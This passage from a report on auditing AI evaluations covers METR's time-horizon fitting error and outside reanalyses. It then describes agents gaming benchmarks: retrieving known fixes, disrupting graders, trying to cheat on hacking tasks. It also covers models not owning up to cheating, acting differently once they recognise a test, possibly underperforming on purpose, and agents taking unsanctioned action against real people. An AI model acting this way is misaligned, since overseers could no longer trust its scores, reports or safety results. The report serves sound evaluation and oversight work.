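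The second term is a penalty that grows with the slope. Adding such a penalty is called regularization, and statisticians often do it to stop a model from fitting noise. METR describes this penalty as a mistake. It made every curve slightly flatter than the results supported.

Flattening the curve changes the 50% horizon most when few results are near that horizon. A strong agent can do most of the tasks, so the data determine the upper part of its curve much better than the lower part. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on 71-minute tasks, a curve through that point with a slope of 0.6 reaches 50% at 12 hours, while one with a slope of 0.5 reaches it at 19 hours. For a weak agent, the data mostly determine the lower part of the curve, and flattening the curve tends to shorten the 50% horizon.

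The actual penalty had a smaller effect than the one in this example. Removing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons, which had been too low.

A 20% change is small compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. But the penalty favoured strong models over weak ones, so it probably made progress look slightly faster than it was. At the 131-day doubling time METR had estimated, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress.

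METR's founder, Beth Barnes, discusses the mistake in an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. She says that the penalty had little effect while METR had plenty of data, but began to matter as models approached the limit of the task suite. She concludes that researchers should always look at their data on a graph. An analysis also needs rechecking as models improve, since someone who tested this code in early 2025 could reasonably have decided that the penalty was harmless.

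It is unclear whether publishing the code helped anyone find the mistake. METR's explanation of the correction doesn't identify who found it, nor does its update log or its *Progress Report* (2026), which lists the correction among the group's outputs. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), linked to the analysis code, and at least one outsider had reproduced its headline result by the end of that year. The correction came about a year after the paper.

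Two checks could have exposed the fault, though reproducing the result with METR's code would not have. An auditor could write a new program from the published formula and run it on METR's data. Or the auditor could simulate many sets of results for an agent with a known horizon and slope, and see whether METR's code recovers those values. In the simulation, the penalty would make the estimated slopes too low on average.

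The penalty is still in the code, but METR raised the 10 in the formula to 100,000, so the β² term has no practical effect. An auditor who finds the term should therefore test how much it changes the result before reporting an error.

### How much other choices matter

After finding one mistake, METR tested how much its other choices affected the results. It concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was then the longest and so depended most on assumptions about the curve. Figures below marked "about" are calculated from percentage changes that METR reports.

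| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 70 minutes |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes | about 95 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | about 50 minutes |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes | 61 minutes |

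The choice of curve matters because AI agents sometimes fail very easy tasks. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the formula predicts 99.9% success on one-minute tasks. Failing one of these tasks lowers the log-likelihood almost ten times as much as failing a task with a predicted 50% chance of success, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve.

METR showed how strong this effect is by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

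METR then tried about ten alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the alternatives, METR repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. That is a fairly good reason to prefer 8 hours to 12 for Opus 4.6, although METR did not spend long configuring each alternative.

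Restricting the analysis to private tasks tests for contamination. About 15% of the tasks are public, and removing them changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of the removal of RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed.

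Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation problems of this kind. METR therefore suspects that the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result. This is plausible, but the reanalysis can't rule out contamination, because removing the public tasks also removes a type of work at which the model is unusually good. New private tasks of the same type would be a better test.

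Task lengths are uncertain too. METR pays people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or estimates the length if nobody succeeds. It calculates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest therefore probably include many whose lengths are overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Using an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric one would raise the average times by about 25%.

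Nobody can remove the noise from the task lengths, so METR added more, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but the result is very uncertain. Doubling the noise in simulations sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. A simpler check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

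METR concludes that its estimates generally stay within their confidence intervals under reasonable analysis choices. But most of the changes it tried lower the 50% horizons of recent models, and the intervals don't reflect this because they cover only the sampling of tasks and attempts. These checks suggest that the true horizon is more likely to be below the estimate than above it, which a reader couldn't tell from an interval running from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

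Robustness checks in social science, such as those by Brodeur and colleagues, mostly test whether a reported effect is still there after a reasonable change to the analysis. A time horizon is a quantity, so its robustness depends on how precise a claim it has to support. The claim that Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon is not very robust. The claim that horizons have grown roughly exponentially needs much less precision, because a 40% error is small compared with growth from seconds to hours.

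### Reanalyses by outsiders

Several people outside METR have tested that broader claim with the public data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. It also suggests that the exponential trend may have followed almost automatically from the logistic curve.

In the comments, a METR employee tested the suspicion by fitting straight lines instead of logistic curves, and another reader tested it with a method that uses only tasks of similar length. Both still found an exponential trend. The critic then moved towards the view that the choice of curve doesn't affect the trend, but the complaint about the small number of tasks stands.

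In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a contributor of one of METR's tasks reproduced the headline result and found that leaving out tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated made almost no difference. The contributor also noticed that METR's data listed the easy version of their task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 hours. Few other people would have spotted this, and the contributor could do so only because METR had published the length of each task.

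The contributor then kept only fully private tasks, and the predicted date for agents that can do month-long tasks moved to mid-2039. METR's researchers replied that this filter had also removed all the very short tasks, which left no usable results for the oldest models. A METR author calculated that, with such restricted data, an 80% interval for the date ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. After restoring the short tasks, the contributor got a date of mid-2030, about half a year later than with the full set. Reanalyses can contain errors, so an auditor should show the original team a surprising result before publishing it.

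The analysts disagree much more about 80% horizons. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss used a standard method from educational testing that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months was close to METR's, but Moss's 80% horizon for what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5 was about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42.

Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Barry's best guess was that Moss had treated measured and estimated task lengths alike, so errors in the estimates looked like real differences in difficulty. The problem is worst for long tasks, since people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest. Moss withdrew one criticism of METR's method during the exchange, but the two did not settle why their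 results differed. Until someone does, the 80% horizons deserve much less trust than the 50% ones.

Moss also found that four shapes of growth fit the data equally well but lead to very different forecasts. If growth stays exponential, agents will be able to do tasks that take a person 125 years by mid-2032. If it follows one of the other shapes, in which growth accelerates, they will get there by the end of 2029. In a further reanalysis, Korenblit allowed for errors in task lengths and found a possible acceleration in early 2024, but a trend without it fit almost as well. Checking the code can't show which trend is right, because the existing results don't contain enough information.

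Some reanalyses measure a different quantity from the original. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, and finds a doubling time of 1.9 months. This result doesn't contradict METR's slower trend, so an auditor should record it as an answer to a different question, not as a failed reproduction.

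### Auditing an analysis script

The analysis is the part of evaluation code most like ordinary scientific software. It takes a file of results and returns a number, without calling a model or running an agent, so a withdrawn model or a change of provider can't affect it. Auditors can therefore use the methods of scientific audits nearly unchanged, including a strict rule for what counts as a match.

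After the rerun, the auditor should plot the fitted curve over the results, as Barnes advises, and then apply the two checks that could have exposed METR's penalty. A second person who hasn't seen the code should write a new program from the description. If the two programs disagree on the same data, one of them has a bug or the description is incomplete.

The auditor should list the reasonable robustness checks before running any, and then report every result. METR's list is a good start for any score that depends on a fitted curve: a different curve, a different weighting, private items only, and plausible errors in the inputs. For a simple percentage like the 94%, the list might contain only the treatment of time-outs and the rule for combining repeated attempts.

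Checking the analysis takes little effort once the files are public. Gulyas (2026) refitted METR's data in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, using a curve that only has to fall as tasks get longer, and published code that repeats the whole analysis with one command.

Secrecy is also less of an obstacle here than in other parts of an audit. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, but outsiders were able to do all these reanalyses because METR published each task's length and each agent's results. A developer with a dangerous test could publish the same data, with numbers in place of the prompts. Outsiders still couldn't judge METR's choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty in its results.

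## When the model under test affects the result

Audits of scientific code assume, without needing to say so, that the object of a study doesn't respond to the program that measures it. The answers in the European Social Survey stay the same whichever script reads them. When Chang's program swapped its measurements, the protein crystals did not contribute to the error.

A language model, by contrast, receives the test as input and may behave differently if the prompt looks like a test. An agent also works inside the test environment, often with internet access, so it may be able to find the answer or satisfy the grader without doing the task. A rerun recreates the same conditions, so it will usually return the same misleading score.

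### Answers that the agent looked up

SWE-Bench Pro builds its tasks from past changes to real software, so the solutions may be online. In 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, measured how often agents use these solutions, and Jain reports the company's results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting, without seeing which runs had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the fix on the public web and sometimes in the project history supplied with the task.

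Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access, except for package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models compare, but its own model had the largest drop, which makes the finding more credible.

The 63% figure covers about 400 tasks, but the score fell by the equivalent of only about 100. So the model could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of those 400 tasks without looking up the answers. An auditor who simply struck out every success that involved a looked-up answer would get a score of 32%, far below what the model achieved without the answers. Transcripts can show that a score is unreliable, but estimating the correct score requires a closed run.

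Even the 73.0% is approximate. It could be too low because blocking the internet also removes documentation that a programmer would normally consult, or too high because the model may remember some fixes from training. The prompt matters too, since Jain found more attempts to retrieve answers when Cursor told the model to work without stopping.

Looking up fixes may also help explain how the best model in OpenAI's audit of this benchmark passed dozens of broken tasks, because a copy of the original solution will pass even a test that rejects every other solution.

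### How often agents do this

Government evaluators have found the same behaviour. Hamin and Edelman, writing in December 2025 for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it is implemented. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the scoring.

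CAISI used an AI tool to search its old transcripts. It found successes due to solution contamination in at least 0.3% of the transcripts for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% of those for SWE-bench Verified. On an internal test, it found successes due to grader gaming in at least 4.8% of transcripts, where agents disrupted the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

These rates are far below Cursor's, but CAISI presents them as lower bounds, and the models in its Cybench transcripts were GPT-5 and older. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences between newer models. The team, from the AI data company Scale AI, examined 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. The table shows the SWE-Bench Pro results, counting a task if any successful run on it involved deliberate cheating.

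| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with deliberate cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

The recent falls are too large to come only from the newer models failing the tasks on which the older ones cheated. Fable 5 had cheated on 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. But the team did not standardise access to the internet or the project history, so the newer models may have had fewer chances to find the answers.

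In some tests, models try to cheat more often than they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate of attempts at 14.1%. AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and its rate of attempts, and it suspects that the details of training matter more. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model tries to cheat as often as another model or an older version does.

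### Reading and sorting the transcripts

The auditor needs transcripts of the runs behind the published score, because a new run may reach its answers differently. A small random sample is enough to detect a problem as common as the one Cursor found. But if only 1% of successes involve cheating, a sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time, and the auditor would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. CAISI recommends AI tools for this reason and asks evaluators to describe their review method when they report results.

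As with faulty tasks, an AI can read every successful transcript and people can check what it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. The AI should not know the published score. Luo and colleagues sort successes into three groups:

- **Legitimate:** the agent did the intended task.
- **Unearned:** the grader accepted work that did not meet the requirements, but there is too little evidence of deliberate cheating.
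- **Violation:** the transcript shows how the agent got round the task, that it chose to do so, and that this affected the grade or was meant to.

A better grader may be enough to fix an unearned pass, but fixing a violation usually requires changing what the agent can access.

Auditors should base these labels on what the agent did. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models did not consistently acknowledge cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Reviewers for *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, count an attempt only if the agent's commands show the purpose. They never require a stated intention, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. People checked each counted case by hand, and the published audit data include 11 borderline cases that the reviewers did not count.

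The AI reader needs checking as well. Two of the Scale AI researchers separately labelled 39 transcripts and agreed on 31. Their AI judges matched all 31, which is encouraging, but transcripts the researchers agreed on were presumably easier to label. Even for those, a perfect result on 31 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%.

### Rerunning in a closed environment

Before the closed run, the auditor should decide what access the task requires. A test of web research needs the web, but a test of fixing old bugs rarely needs the project's later history. The auditor then removes all other access and confirms that the reference solution still passes.

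Blocking the route that an agent used may leave another one open. In one task that Luo and colleagues repaired, repeating the agent's recorded commands no longer revealed the protected material, so the repair seemed to work. But a second copy remained in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Auditors should therefore run fresh attempts after a repair and read the transcripts. Fresh attempts also show whether the task is still solvable. Before another task was repaired, three models had all looked up the answer. Afterwards, only Fable 5 solved it, once in three tries.

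A closed environment also protects outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test in July 2026.

The audit should report both scores with the conditions for each. For Cursor's test, it would report that the model scored 87.1% with access to the web and project history and 73.0% without, and that it retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes with access. A customer whose programmers can search the web might reasonably care about the higher score, but that score isn't evidence that the model can fix bugs nobody has fixed before.

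### Models that recognise a test

A model sometimes works out that it is taking a test and uses that knowledge to find the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted its answer key. Sealing the environment would prevent this, but a model that thinks it is being watched could still behave more carefully.

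Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound on what the models would notice unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly.

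A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, and if it does, it may do better or worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

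*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how 35 open models responded to harmful requests under different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The researchers conclude that benchmarks overstate safety, but these averages don't support a simple version of that claim, since the "real" framing reduced compliance slightly more than the "grader" one. The number of significant effects also depended on the scoring method. A model judge found 21 among 140 comparisons, while a keyword match found one.

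A mention of testing affected Claude Fable 5.2 much more than the older Fable 5.1. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in an environment that tempted models to take a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one environment, and Fable 5.2 did exploit a flaw in a Terminal-Bench task that nobody had designed as a trap.

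### Claims that a behaviour is absent

Test recognition most weakens claims that a model never does something. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests for deception and finds none. If the tests resemble real use, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But suppose the model recognised 800 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves in real use. Then only the other 200 are informative, and the upper limit rises to about 1.5%. If it recognised all 1,000, the result provides no evidence about what it does when it believes the situation is real.

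The auditor can't find the informative 200 by searching for remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports internal signs that six open models distinguish tests from ordinary conversations. At least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test didn't mention being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which replies would. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Montoya, Haskins and Adams) describes models trained to write code differently in tests, which still did so after the researchers suppressed every detected remark about testing.

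Developers with access to a model's internals can do better, but their reports may still leave out what an auditor most needs, which is how much the model's awareness of a test changed its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one alignment audit, Anthropic's tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. Cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of what the model would have done without that awareness. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down, or by how much.

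A model that recognises a test for a dangerous ability could deliberately underperform, so a low score doesn't establish that the model lacks the ability.

### What experiments on people can teach

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In 1962 Martin Orne described "demand characteristics", the cues participants use to guess what an experimenter expects. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares these cues with those that lead a model to recognise a test.

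Such cues don't always spoil an experiment. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a study by Mummolo and Peterson in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects, in a sample of more than 12,000. This is less reassuring for AI evaluations. An experiment usually compares two groups who both know they are in a study, so a reaction that is the same in both cancels out. A safety test usually reports a rate for one model, with no second group to cancel its reaction to being tested. Comparing two models doesn't solve this if one recognises tests more often.

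Mummolo and Peterson's method carries over well to AI models. An auditor can run the refusal test unchanged, then with a sentence saying that it is a test, and then with one describing its purpose. Unlike a person, a model can start each run with no memory of the others. The auditor has to open a new conversation for every prompt, because in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* the models grew more suspicious as a single conversation went on. If the refusal rate stays near 94% across all three versions, the score is probably not very sensitive to those cues, though a model that had already recognised the original prompts as a test might not react to being told.

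Cover stories carry over less well to AI evaluation. Experimenters often hide a study's purpose behind a believable task, and test designers can do the same. But according to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a model's suspicion depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario looks. Adding convincing names and email headers to a task that nobody would assign may therefore do little to reduce suspicion.

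Psychologists also ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. AISI's results on cheating give reason to distrust a model's account of its own conduct, but an auditor can instead show the transcript to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend reporting such measurements alongside safety results.

The best check on a laboratory finding about people is often to observe them in ordinary life. For a model, that means comparing test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. An outside auditor can do this only if the developer provides the records, and privacy may limit what the developer can share. Until someone makes the comparison, the developer should claim only that the behaviour did not appear in these tests, and state how easily the model can recognise them as tests.

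## Publishing the audit and getting errors corrected

An audit helps people who rely on a score only if they can see how the auditor reached the verdict. The developer then has to correct any errors it found before the public record improves.

### What an audit report should contain

The report should quote the claim exactly and give the version and date of the document it came from, because developers edit these documents after publication. It should then list the materials the auditor saw, every change to the code, and the tolerance the auditor chose before the rerun. After that, it should answer each of the three audit questions separately, include the developer's reply, and state what the auditor could not check. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also asks evaluators to state the purpose of an evaluation and the uses it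 should inform.

METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a good example of a published audit. METR listed five claims in a table and judged, for each one, whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. These judgements can differ. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on outside evidence and found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate.

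METR also graded each problem. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant one adds real uncertainty without overturning it, and a critical one probably affects it. The same scale works for evaluation code, as in this invented report on the refusal test.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The model refused 94% of harmful requests" (system card, version of 1 June). The developer required 90% for release. |
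| Materials | Seen in confidence: prompts, template, settings, saved replies, grader, verdicts, aggregation script, six final runs. Refused: logs of earlier runs. |
| Changes to the code | Updated one outdated call to the provider's library. Grader unchanged. |
| Tolerance | Exactly 94 for the saved replies, 3 points for new replies |
| Does the code run? | Yes, after the one change. Two people got it running separately. |
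| Does it return the published number? | Yes. The saved replies scored 94. Six new runs averaged 92.8% and the developer's six averaged 94.0% (90% interval for the difference: −2.8 to +0.4 points). |
| Is the number right? | No. Two people read all 100 saved replies. Of the recorded refusals, 12 gave harmful help, and 2 recorded failures were refusals. The correct score is 84%. |
| Severity | Critical, because 84% is below the release requirement |
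| Developer's reply | Says one of the 12 was a refusal, which would make the score 85%. Will correct the system card. |
| Not checked | Whether the model recognised the prompts as a test, whether they resemble real misuse, whether they were in the training data |

The summary should open with the 84%, because a headline that the 94% "reproduced" would be true but badly misleading. The auditor should also publish the code changes and item-by-item verdicts, with dangerous text removed, so that others can check the audit.

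The auditor should show the developer a draft before publishing and set a deadline for replying. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the final text on 27 April, and published on 8 May.

### How journals and AI developers record corrections

When someone finds an error in a scientific article, the journal can publish a dated notice and link it to the article. It normally issues a correction if the main conclusions survive and a retraction if they don't, and a retracted article usually stays online with a clear label. Preprint servers keep earlier versions of a paper, and data editors catch some errors before publication. The process is often slow, and Chang's protein structure was retracted only after five years, but an editor who didn't write the paper makes the decision.

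AI developers have adopted part of this system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 opens with a dated list of changes. On 25 June, 16 days after publication, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. It also admitted that the published scores for BenchCAD, one of its benchmarks, came from runs that did not yet include a grading change the card had described, so an auditor who followed the original description would have built the wrong grader.

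Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has a similar correction. Six days after publication, Anthropic changed the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone who had already rerun the test with the limit might have got a lower score and blamed the code.

Developers also sometimes make larger corrections, as when OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. But the developer decides whether an error deserves a notice, and outcomes varied widely in three cases from 2026.

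### The GPT-6 Astra launch figures

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in a blog post with benchmark scores for its own and rival models. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Fortune, 2026), Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that several scores had changed.

| Score | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | About three hours later | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
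| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. It was more specific about one change, a rise in Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and OpenAI was considering going back to 5.5%.

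Noise could explain a fall in the hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% only if the test is small. With 200 questions, the fall is about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Chance would almost never produce the same fall with 2,000 questions, where it is about four standard errors. The system card omits the number of test items, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini, so nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation properly.

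Both models' hallucination rates also returned to exactly their earlier values, which would be unlikely if OpenAI had rerun the evaluation. OpenAI more likely switched between two existing sets of results, perhaps from different settings or graders.

Two Anthropic models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on a healthcare test, and Sol's higher hacking score made Astra's improvement over it look smaller, so the changes don't show that OpenAI set out to flatter Astra. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common, but that companies should report what changed in the assessment when they revise a score. One dated line per change would have been enough. Without these notes, readers depended on a web archive, so an auditor should save a copy of every claim on the day it appears.

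### The honesty charts in the Claude Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, charts how models respond to questions with false premises. The chart's caption is "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the highest bar, at 80.0%. Yet in the text below the chart, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the model most likely to push back on a false premise.

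A second chart, captioned "Hallucination rate", has the same problem. It covers requests that need a missing tool or missing information. Mythos Preview again has the highest bars, 84.8% and 93.8%, but Anthropic writes that the model had the lowest hallucination rate in both settings.

The captions are almost certainly wrong. According to the text, Anthropic chose the prompts for the second chart because Claude Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate on them. For missing tools, the chart shows 26.0% for Opus 4.6 and 61.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these were hallucination rates, Opus 4.6 would have done far better than Haiku on prompts selected to make Opus 4.6 fail. The numbers fit the text if they are the share of replies without a hallucination, which would mean Mythos Preview hallucinated in 15.2% and 6.2% of cases.

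The mistake resembles Chang's reversed sign, except that a careful reader could notice this one from the document alone, and at least one did. That reader also found that Opus 4.6 flagged the first chart when asked to look for problems in the card's plots. A developer could run a check like that in minutes before publication.

Anthropic revised the card on 8 April. It fixed two model names, removed a quotation that came from a different model, and updated an outside group's findings, but left both captions unchanged. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a reader's guide to the card, describes the bars as honesty and non-hallucination rates. It is unclear whether Anthropic had relabelled the charts before the guide was written or its author inferred their meaning from the text.

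### Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* needed at least two corrections, and neither error was in evaluation code. An outside reviewer found one, and Anthropic found the other.

The first concerned a survey of 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In fact, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

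This is the same mistake as counting a timed-out call as a refusal. It changed only one answer in 16, but METR rated it a significant issue. Readers could not have found it from the public report.

METR expected Anthropic to fix the sentence, so it published one review of the report as it stood, which it recommends to readers, and another that assumed the fix. Other auditors should copy this practice, because otherwise a developer could correct an error just before the audit appears and leave no public trace of it.

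Anthropic made the second correction in its August report, where it changed its assessment of the chemical and biological risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had discovered that its filters against biological weapons were not running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate them. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people. Anthropic had left these platforms out of its February analysis.

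Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractors' messages. The search flagged 62 transcripts as high risk, excluding those by Anthropic's own teams and deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Rerunning the February tests would not have revealed the gap, because the error was in Anthropic's choice of what to examine.

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. This change is an update because it describes the situation in August, whereas the change to the biological rating corrects what Anthropic had published about February. Developers should label updates and corrections differently and add a notice to the old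 report, so that someone who finds only that report learns that its rating has changed.

### What slows correction and what speeds it up

Release schedules leave little time for checking. Chen told Forlini that the checkpoint, the harness and the grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. Risk reports also have deadlines. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review part of its August report, and the model described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the criticism fair and said it would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but published the report anyway.

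High scores also help companies win customers and hire engineers, so admitting an error that raised a score hurts the company. In 2025 Meta denied that it had inflated the scores of its Llama 4 model. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them.

A company can bias its scores without dishonesty by rechecking only disappointing results. Suppose ten scores contain errors, five too high and five too low. If staff investigate only the low ones, they will correct five scores upwards and leave the five that are too high unchanged.

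No outside editor can overrule the company. At OpenAI, separate research teams calculate the scores and pass them to a central team for publication. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of its risk reports, but The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not done so. Embedded evaluators could do part of an outside editor's job, though on terms the company sets.

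*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for challenging a developer's claims. Each evaluation report would link to a form and name the team that has to respond. The developer would publish its review criteria and deadlines, and a confirmed finding would lead to a correction or further testing. The auditor of the refusal test would then know where to send the 84% result and when to expect an answer. The developer would still decide challenges to its own claims, but others could see if it missed a deadline.

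Competition can speed up correction. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a failure. The review found similar incidents in Anthropic's own tests, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Independent evaluators can publish a second result for readers to compare. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, has published reports separately from the developers. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. The Arc Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, got 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one, so readers could see how much the harness mattered.

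Members of the public often recheck results fastest, but only the results they can see, such as a chart in a system card or a score on a public benchmark.

### Reporting standards, checklists and badges

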